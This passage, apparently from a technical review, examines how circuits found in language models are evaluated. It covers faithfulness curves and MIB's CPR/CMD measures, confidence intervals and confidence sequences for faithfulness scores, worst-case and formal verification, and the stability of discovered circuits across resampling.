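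A good completeness score can also be misleading, because removing general-purpose parts ruins the target task along with many others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure "kill", which is one minus the completeness score, and subtract the average damage to other tasks to get a "net" score. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest by signed value disrupted the target task about as much as the best methods did on four of five tasks. On three tasks, though, the net score was negative, so the other tasks suffered more on average than the target. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP layer alone destroyed performance on every task they tested.

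Hanna and colleagues used faithfulness at different circuit sizes to question another common check, the overlap between an automatically found circuit and a trusted one. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for the task of completing a year with a later one was 51% faithful.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact activation patching on subject-verb agreement. At around 250 edges, less than 1% of GPT-2 small's total, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and edges with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. But the EAP circuit had poor faithfulness, while the other two scored well. Hanna and colleagues think EAP had probably missed a crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer. A single score at 250 edges would show only that the EAP circuit is unfaithful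 at that size. A curve also shows how many more edges EAP needs before its circuits become faithful.

### Two areas under one curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses these curves to compare discovery methods. Mueller and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not depend on any one threshold, so they reduced each curve to an area. They defined two such areas, one for each of the aims that researchers had pursued under the name "faithfulness". The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

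$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. A high CPR means that the method finds circuits that do the task well. A low CMD means that its circuits behave like the model, including any parts of the model that make it worse at the task.

An invented example shows how the two can disagree:

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
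|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

The trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, gives method B a CPR of

$$0.1 \cdot \frac{0 + 0.3}{2} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{0.3 + 1.3}{2} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1.3 + 1}{2} = 0.91.$$

Method A gets 0.855, so B wins. For CMD, the distances from 1 at the four points are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for A, and 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for B. The same rule gives 0.145 for A and 0.36 for B, so A wins clearly. (The figure for B is too high, because its curve crosses 1 between two of the points. The exact area between the plotted lines and 1 is 0.276, which is still worse than A's.)

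B's lead in CPR comes entirely from the score of 1.3. With that score capped at 1, B's area falls to 0.775. Someone looking for components that push the model towards the right answer might still prefer B, while someone trying to explain what the model does should prefer A.

### How MIB runs the comparison

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They use resample ablation with a fixed counterfactual (their term for the corrupted prompt) for each example, so every method is tested with the same substitution. The metric is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer.

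The circuit track covers twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately:

| Task | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 40,000 sentences with two names | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | About 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple choice | 260 questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
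| ARC Easy | 5,000 school science questions | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC Challenge | 2,500 harder science questions | Llama-3.1 8B |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and chose the other tasks because researchers had not. Asking how a model does a task only makes sense if the model is reasonably good at it. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it is included only for IOI. Anyone can develop a method on the public data and submit its circuits for scoring on a private test set. The IOI sentences in the private set contain names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

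In the original comparison, two kinds of method performed best: attribution methods such as EAP-IG, and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a paper from a competition built on the benchmark, reports that an ensemble combining EAP variants with edge pruning later took first place on both CPR and CMD.

By September 2026, the leader was Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). MAttr is a form of mask optimisation. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, ablates the components ranked too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking to improve the result, so that one ranking has to work at all sizes. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard for the version that ranks edges, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

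### Scores above the model's own

On MIB's grid, circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 0.999. An average of 5.6 is possible only if many of the circuits have logit differences several times as far above the floor as the full model's. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, because the average distance from 1 is at least as large as the distance between the average and 1. A useless ranking, whose circuits recovered nothing until every edge was included, would have a CMD of only 0.75. By CMD, then, the method that leads on CPR produces circuits much further from the model than circuits that do nothing.

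Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder version of this when they compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set, using circuits made of whole components instead of edges. MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from scores above 1. Its average CMD works out to about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. They ran JuntaLearner only once for each combination, so small differences could be due to chance, but this difference is large.

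Overshoot, a faithfulness score above 1, has several possible causes, and the curve does not show which one is at work:

- The circuit may leave out parts that normally hold the answer back, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.
- The ablation may have side effects, if the substituted activations happen to strengthen the correct answer.
- The search may have selected for overshoot. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr to maximise the logit difference, with no penalty for exceeding the model's.
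- The average may give too much weight to a few prompts. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as a mean of ratios, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a ratio of means.

Overshoot is evidence about the model only in the first case. Researchers can check for this case by adding the suspected negative components back to the circuit and seeing whether the score returns to about 1.

### The choice of size scale

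Mueller and colleagues placed most of their ten circuit sizes below 10% of the edges, but they compute the area under the curve on a linear scale, where small circuits take up hardly any width. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half of all edges gets 40% of the weight, and the full model, which always scores 1, gets 25%. The six sizes up to 5% of the edges, which is about the size researchers usually hope to find, share just over 7%. Arora and colleagues note that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its curve has to rise to 1 at the end.

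On a logarithmic scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that switching to this scale can reverse a ranking, using two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In the early curve, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour. The late curve stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The late curve has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the early curve scores higher on their own measure, the circuit recognition score (CRS), at 0.76 against 0.59.

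Arora and colleagues also propose a logarithmic measure, compactness, even though their method leads on CPR. The four measures differ as follows:

| Measure | Size scale | Effect of a score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | Linear | Improves the result |
| CMD | Linear | Worsens the result |
| CRS | Logarithmic | None, since scores stop at 1 |
| Compactness | Logarithmic | Cannot occur, since it uses accuracy |

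The newer measures also have drawbacks. CRS treats a circuit with three times the model's logit difference as if it matched the model. Compactness counts how often the circuit ranks the correct answer above the counterfactual one, so it misses any improvement too small to change which answer ranks higher. Both also depend on the smallest size in the grid, because a logarithmic scale cannot start at zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) instead keeps the distance from the model at each size, but clips it so that extreme values cannot dominate.

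The choice of scale can also affect how researchers design their methods. MAttr normally draws circuit sizes uniformly during training, which suits a linear scale. This version roughly matches or beats integrated gradients, an older attribution method, on compactness, depending on the type of component. When Arora and colleagues drew sizes uniformly on a logarithmic scale, MAttr beat integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell somewhat.

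Because the rankings depend so much on the measure, a study that reports only one measure is hard to compare with studies that use another. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares methods on MIB by CMD, while *Matryoshka attribution* reports its main results as CPR scores. Publishing the curves would let readers compute whichever area they need.

### Ranking methods and certifying circuits

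All points on a curve share the same ablation, corrupted prompts and metric, so changing one of these can move the whole curve. A method that scores best at every circuit size under resample ablation may not score best under mean ablation.

Even a method with an excellent curve can return the wrong circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best achievable CPR or CMD for a realistic network, so these areas are useful mainly for comparing methods. They also trained a separate model to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified, so that they could measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others.

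Models with known circuits are scarce. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. To create more models with known circuits, the study trained transformers to follow 30 small programs whose circuits were known, but only 8 passed its check.

An average over many tasks can also hide a method's failure on a particular task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments covered fifteen combinations of model and task. EAP-IG with signed values had an average CRS for faithfulness of 0.48, but it scored 0.07 on its worst combination, where its ranking was nearly useless.

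A circuit claim is about one circuit, which is a single point on the curve. Researchers still have to choose a circuit size, but the curve shows how much that choice affects the score. If faithfulness climbs steeply to 0.9 at 2% of the edges and then stays level, a cut-off at 2% is easy to defend, and one at 3% would give almost the same score. If the curve is still climbing at the chosen size, or swings up and down around it, the score depends heavily on the cut-off.

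Some swings in a curve may be noise, because each point is an average over a limited number of prompts. For some of the multiple-choice and ARC combinations, Vaidyanathan and colleagues had as few as 17 test pairs for their kill and net curves, which is few enough that two curves can cross by chance.

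## How precisely is a given circuit's score known?

Chance affects every faithfulness score, not only those computed from 17 test pairs. Once researchers have chosen a circuit, an ablation method and a metric, they can estimate how much the score would change on new prompts.

### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Let $s_i$ be the circuit's score on prompt $i$ and $\bar{s}$ the average over $n$ prompts. The standard error estimates how much that average would typically vary from one batch of $n$ prompts to the next:

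$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval is $\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,SE$. If researchers drew many batches of prompts and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average over all possible prompts. The widest spread that Miller and colleagues found across IOI prompts roughly fits a standard deviation of 0.4. With that standard deviation, the interval is ±0.08 for 100 prompts and ±0.025 for 1,000. Halving the width requires four times as many prompts.

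In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score in language model evaluations. (This is a different Miller from the one in Miller and colleagues.) The same standard error formula works for any faithfulness score that is a simple average of per-prompt scores.

Because a ratio of means is not a plain average, researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty. They draw $n$ prompts with replacement from the original set, keep each prompt's two logit differences (the circuit's and the model's) together, and recompute the ratio. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval. The circuit stays the same throughout. To measure how much the circuit itself varies, they could rerun the search on each redrawn dataset.

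A mean of ratios is harder to handle when the full model's logit difference can come very close to zero. The per-prompt ratios may then have no finite variance, and their average may not converge as $n$ grows. If the sample happens to contain no extreme prompts, the standard error will be far too small. The bootstrap has the same problem because it can only redraw prompts already in the sample. The ratio of means avoids this problem unless the model's average logit difference is close to zero, in which case the model can hardly do the task.

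### Comparing two circuits

When two circuits run on the same prompts, researchers should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error of the differences. The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

Treating two circuits' scores as unrelated leaves out the covariance term in the variance of their difference. If both scores have the same variance and their correlation is $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1 - \rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as using ten times as many prompts would. (Evan Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) Circuits for the same task often share edges and fail on the same prompts, so high correlations are plausible. Two circuits'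 intervals can therefore overlap even when the paired difference is clearly not zero.

Comparing many circuits raises the risk of a false positive. Six circuits make 15 pairs. If the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and argues that a ranking needs both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

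### Prompts from the same template

These formulas assume the prompts are independent draws from the population the claim covers. Wang and colleagues' prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) all come from 15 templates. The prompts are independent draws if the claim covers only sentences these templates can produce. But if it covers IOI in general, the templates are a sample of just 15, and a hundred sentences from one template are near copies of each other.

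The same problem arises in ordinary evaluations when several questions refer to one text. Evan Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include the covariances between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

For groups of equal size $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ between members, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 1,500 prompts, 100 from each template, and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the prompts give about as much precision as 138 independent ones. Writing new templates would then improve the estimate much more than filling the old ones with more names.

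A bootstrap can also account for groups of related examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and circuit researchers could resample whole templates in the same way. With only 15 templates, though, even the resulting confidence interval would be rough.

### Intervals that allow repeated checks

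The ordinary interval's 95% guarantee holds only if researchers choose $n$ in advance. They may instead check the score after 100 prompts, check again after 500, and stop when they like the result. Each check gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, so the overall error rate rises above 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which Amir Asiaee presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, takes statistical methods that allow for repeated checks and adapts them to experiments on network internals.

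Asiaee first asks researchers to declare what they are averaging over. The estimand is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ a distribution of interventions and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1. For a circuit, $Y$ can be the share of the logit difference that returns when researchers restore the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run:

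$$Y = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the logit difference, and clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Because $Y$ is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds for any sample size. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $n$ independent scores lies within

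$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$. Solving for $n$ gives $n \geq \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(2/0.05)$ is 3.689, so a half-width of 0.05 takes 738 runs and one of 0.01 takes 18,445. This interval still requires researchers to fix $n$ in advance.

A confidence sequence removes that requirement. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with 95% probability all contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. The simplest version that Asiaee uses divides the permitted error, $\delta = 0.05$, among all possible sample sizes. Sample size $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. Putting $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's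 formula at 738 runs gives a half-width of about 0.109 instead of 0.05. A half-width of 0.05 takes about 4,170 runs, nearly six times as many.

### Betting against candidate values

Hoeffding's bound is wide because it has to hold for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed confidence sequences that become narrower when the scores vary less. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every score before seeing it. After $n$ scores, the gambler has

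$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the size and direction of the bet and may depend only on earlier scores. If the true mean is $m$, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, researchers can rule out $m$ at 95% confidence. The values that remain form the confidence set.

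Suppose every score is 0.97 and the candidate value is 0.90. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows, each run multiplies the money by 1.035, so it passes 20 after 88 runs. The simple confidence sequence would need nearly 2,000 runs to rule out 0.90.

Asiaee tested whether the 95% betting interval's guarantee still holds when the interval is checked repeatedly. In each of 500 evaluations, the program checked the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The interval contained the true value in 96.6% of the evaluations.

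Researchers may also want to sample more of the interventions that look likely to break a circuit, but a plain average of the resulting scores would underestimate $\theta$. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. The sampler draws from a mixture $q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}$, where $\tilde{q}$ favours the suspected failures, and each score gets the weight $\Pi(I)/q(I)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an intervention that has a 1% chance under $\Pi$ and a 50% chance under $\tilde{q}$ is drawn 15.7% of the time, so each of its scores gets a weight of 0.064. No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.43 in this example.

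A sampler that learned from past failures did not save runs compared with plain random sampling in a test on five random seeds. Random sampling took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor abstraction's fidelity was below 0.70, while the learning sampler took 118. Random sampling took a median of 1,217 runs to show that a borderline abstraction's fidelity was at least 0.90, while the learning sampler took 3,800.

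### Tests on digit recognition and IOI

Asiaee's first experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Four methods shrank its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. To compare a shrunken network with the original, the test ran both on one image and replaced some of their internal activations with those from a second image. The activation of each unit that the method had kept was replaced with probability $p$. Fidelity is the probability that both networks then predict the same digit.

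These are the results for three of the methods with 256 units:

| Method | Fidelity at $p = 0.5$ | Fidelity at $p = 0.1$ | Runs to certify 0.90 at $p = 0.1$: simple sequence | Same: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units with linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

The fourth method, structured pruning, scored 0.105 at $p = 0.5$, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The choice of $p$ matters far more than sampling error. The same shrunken network can be certified as highly faithful under mild swaps but falls far short of that under severe ones. Even certifying the original network against itself took 64 runs with betting and 889 with the simple sequence.

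In a paired comparison at $p = 0.5$, the difference between merging units and removing random ones was 0.033. The simple sequence gave a margin of ±0.067, which was too wide to show that either method was better. The betting margin was ±0.016, which was narrow enough to exclude zero. An inefficient interval can therefore include zero even when one method is better.

The second experiment tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the simple sequence had a margin of about ±0.070, too wide to separate any of the circuits. With betting, the margin was about ±0.005. The 13-head circuit scored clearly above the 7-head one, but its interval overlapped the 3-head circuit's.

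Certifying a recovery of at least 0.90 for the 13-head circuit took 102 runs with betting and 1,875 with the simple sequence, in line with the 10- to 30-fold reduction that Asiaee reports. The reduction is smaller when betting is compared with an ordinary interval, whose sample size is fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's formula, the ordinary interval would have needed about 356 runs, 3.5 times as many as betting, and unlike betting it would have required a correct guess of the score, 0.972, to choose that sample size.

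The three name movers alone recovered 0.964. This does not show that three heads can perform IOI by themselves, because their clean activations already contain the results of earlier heads. The narrow interval means only that the score is estimated precisely. Asiaee acknowledges this limit and says the method solves the problem of estimation, not whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

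### The effect of clipping

Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 makes these guarantees possible, but it changes what researchers measure. If a circuit scores 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, clipping lowers its average from 1 to 0.75. If a circuit scores 1.5 on every prompt, clipping changes every score to exactly 1 and makes the circuit look perfect. The clipped scores then have no variance, so the betting interval becomes very narrow around 1, even though the circuit overshoots on every prompt. This could easily happen with the IOI circuit, whose median score under edge ablation was well above 100%.

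Clipping also bounds the ratio for prompts with a near-zero denominator, but the resulting score isn't meaningful. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are almost equal, a tiny change in the patched run can push the ratio far above 1 or far below 0, and clipping then scores the prompt as a full success (1) or a complete failure (0).

Asiaee thinks clipping is often acceptable because extreme values may come from interventions that push the network into unrealistic states. Researchers could at least report how many scores they clipped at each end. They could also take each score's distance from 1, clip that distance, and average the results, which would count overshoot as an error. For unbounded scores such as raw logit differences, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers confidence sequences that need no clipping, but their guarantee holds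 only approximately, for large samples.

### Average and worst case

Even a narrow interval for the mean gives little information about the worst prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They used resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's.

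On a million IOI pairs in which the clean and corrupted prompts shared the same place and object, the divergence had a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.53. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the mean would be about ±0.001. But the worst pair had a divergence of about 8.8, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the place and object differ too, and paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. The IOI circuit's mean divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. The worst clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so they hypothesized that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts,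 though their dataset had only eight objects. A circuit for completing a year with a later one did better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

Researchers can bound a high percentile of the divergence instead of the mean. The probability that 59 independent draws all fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so the largest of 59 divergences is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. Stricter bounds need more data. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a fairly tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, needs 31,236 draws. They suggest treating their million crossed pairs as 1,000 draws, because each prompt appears in a thousand pairs. No sample of this kind can bound the maximum, since a failure may be too rare to turn up.

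### Proof over a region of inputs

Formal verification can rule out every failure within a given region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to circuits in image networks. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and replace everything outside the circuit with zeros. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

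$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \leq \delta$$

for every input $z$ in the region, where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the circuit's and the full network's logits for the correct class. The region consists of all images that differ from one of a few chosen images by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. In a second version, the image stays fixed and the proof covers all the substitute activations that a region of other images can produce.

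For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues used a batch of three images. They compared a search that checked candidate circuits only on those images with one that required a proof at every step:

| Dataset | Parts in the network | Circuits from the ordinary search that were robust | Average time of the search with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
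| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. The other search produced only robust circuits, as its procedure guarantees, and they were slightly larger (on MNIST, 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6 for the ordinary search).

The strength of such a proof depends on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01 and the logits to differ by up to 2. When they raised the pixel limit to 0.05, none of the circuits from the ordinary search was robust, and the proven circuits needed almost 29 of the 31 neurons. A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of three images, so it doesn't estimate how the circuit would do on a new image of the same digit. A confidence interval does estimate the average over new images, but it allows for exceptions.

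Verification does not yet work for circuits in language models. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-2 small's, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Text would also require a different kind of region, because a slightly altered token vector usually matches no token, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image. A proof about nearby vectors would therefore not cover other sentences.

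## Would the same procedure find the same circuit again?

All of these intervals and proofs are about a circuit that has already been found. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as an estimator, a procedure that turns a random sample into an estimate. They measure how much the circuit changes when the sample or the settings change.

### Small changes in scores, large changes in edges

A search such as EAP-IG selects edges by their average scores, which are fairly stable. An edge's coefficient of variation, $CV$, is the standard deviation of its score across prompts divided by the size of its mean score. The average over $n$ prompts is typically off by a fraction $CV/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10% for a CV of 1 and 100 prompts.

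Selection magnifies these errors. Suppose a search keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges. Forty of them score far above the cut-off, and the other 60 come from a group of 120 edges that all score within a few percent of it. If chance determines which of the 120 are kept, two runs will share the 40 strong edges and about 30 of the others. About 30 of the 100 edges in each circuit will then be missing from the other, although no average has moved by more than a few percent.

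Researchers usually measure such overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either circuit. For circuits with $a$ and $b$ edges, of which they share $s$,

$$J = \frac{s}{a + b - s}.$$

The two circuits in the example score 70/130, or 0.54. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges score 0.56, and two circuits of that size must share about 89 edges to reach 0.8. The index is lower than the percentage of shared edges, but even 0.54 is far above chance. Two random sets of 100 edges in GPT-2 small would share 0.3 edges on average, which gives an index of roughly 0.0015.

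### The variance study

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task (completing a year with a later one). They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They also measured how much the scores of single edges in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. The CV was near 0.5 when they ablated each edge and measured the exact effect, but often above 1 for EAP's estimates of the same effects. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, since an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. The gradient approximation adds further variation.

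To see how this affects whole circuits, they changed the data in three ways and repeated the search each time. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, generated fresh datasets, and paraphrased the prompts. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Range across models and tasks | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
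| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.33–1.00 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.51–1.00 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.64–0.89 | 15% |

The rows do not cover the same cases, because the study did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five model-task combinations that all three rows include, the mean indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Both perfect scores come from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit has only one edge.

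Redrawing old prompts disturbed the circuits more than generating new ones did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. The prompts may also have differed, since the study took its original IOI dataset from Hanna and colleagues and its generator from Wang and colleagues. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 22% in the fresh datasets. A circuit from the original dataset, without redrawing, also disagreed on 69%, so the bootstrap did not cause the high error.

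An error of 69% also means the circuit mostly fails. The study followed the greedy procedure of Hanna and colleagues, which prunes every node and edge that has no parents or no children in the circuit. The search started with 30 edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, pruning left 7 edges for IOI, 16 for greater-than and 25 for subject-verb agreement. Some of the instability in the Llama models may come from stopping the search before the circuit works. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are a better guide to the stability of a working circuit, because they disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts under the bootstrap. Their mean index was 0.67.

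### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the EAP variant, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the ablation. For each task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven circuits with the group's median circuit. The lowest index for greater-than was 0.086, which works out to 3 shared edges out of 35. The lowest for IOI was 0.071, or 1 out of 14.

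The circuits differed in size, which limits how high the index can be. A 10-edge circuit cannot score above 0.36 against a 28-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. In the greater-than comparison, a 16-edge circuit scored only 0.57 against the 28-edge median circuit, which contained all 16 edges. *Circuit Condensation* therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. Across random seeds, its IOI circuits had a median index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93, so they were mostly smaller and larger versions of one another. In the same table, the index is 205 times what random edge sets of the same sizes would score.

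Méloux and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small by intervening with random noise in the token embeddings, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally made the circuits less faithful and less alike, but above 0.5 the circuits became more stable while performing poorly. Méloux and colleagues suggest an amplitude of about 0.2 as a stress test for this model, because it exposes unstable structure without ruining performance.

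The authors recommend that every circuit study report the mean Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and test how much the circuit depends on them. In the longer term, they would like researchers to describe a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one.

### Is 0.8 a good bar?

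Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. All three averages in their study fall below it, two of them narrowly. Only the one-edge circuit reaches the threshold under the bootstrap, and four of the eight combinations of model and task reach it with fresh datasets.

A fixed bar is convenient, but runs can reach a mean of 0.8 in very different ways. If half the runs return one circuit and half return another, and the two circuits score 0.6 against each other, the mean over all pairs is about 0.8. Each run may look stable even though the search finds two distinct circuits. This may be a concern in practice, since Méloux and colleagues saw several clusters in the index for GPT-2 small. A plot of all the pairwise values would show the clusters.

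The bootstrap can also misjudge how much the circuit would vary on new data. It works well for an average, but it can work poorly for deciding whether that average passes a cut-off. Suppose an edge's true average is exactly at a fixed cut-off and its sample average is normally distributed. The edge would be included in half of fresh datasets, so two fresh datasets would give different results 50% of the time. The bootstrap instead resamples a single dataset, whose average happens to lie above or below the cut-off, and the resampled averages tend to fall on the same side. Depending on the dataset, the share of resamples that include the edge can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. On average, two resamples of the same dataset give different results only 33% of the time.

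For edges further from the cut-off, the error goes in the other direction. If the true average is two standard errors below the cut-off, two fresh datasets give different results in about 4% of cases, and two bootstrap datasets in about 11%. A network has many more weak edges than borderline ones, so the bootstrap could make a whole circuit look less stable than it is. Where researchers can easily generate new prompts, they should rerun the search on fresh datasets. Wu and colleagues come close to this by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000.

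### A stable core

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally. Suppose two 100-edge circuits share 20 edges that account for 95% of the total score in each, and the other 80 edges in each circuit are weak and not shared. Their index is 0.11, which looks like a failure to find the same circuit. Weighting each edge by its score raises the index to 0.90, assuming that the shared edges have the same scores in both circuits. The index can also be high when the circuits differ in an important edge. Two 100-edge circuits that share 99 edges score 0.98, but if one of them lacks the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, only the other may work.

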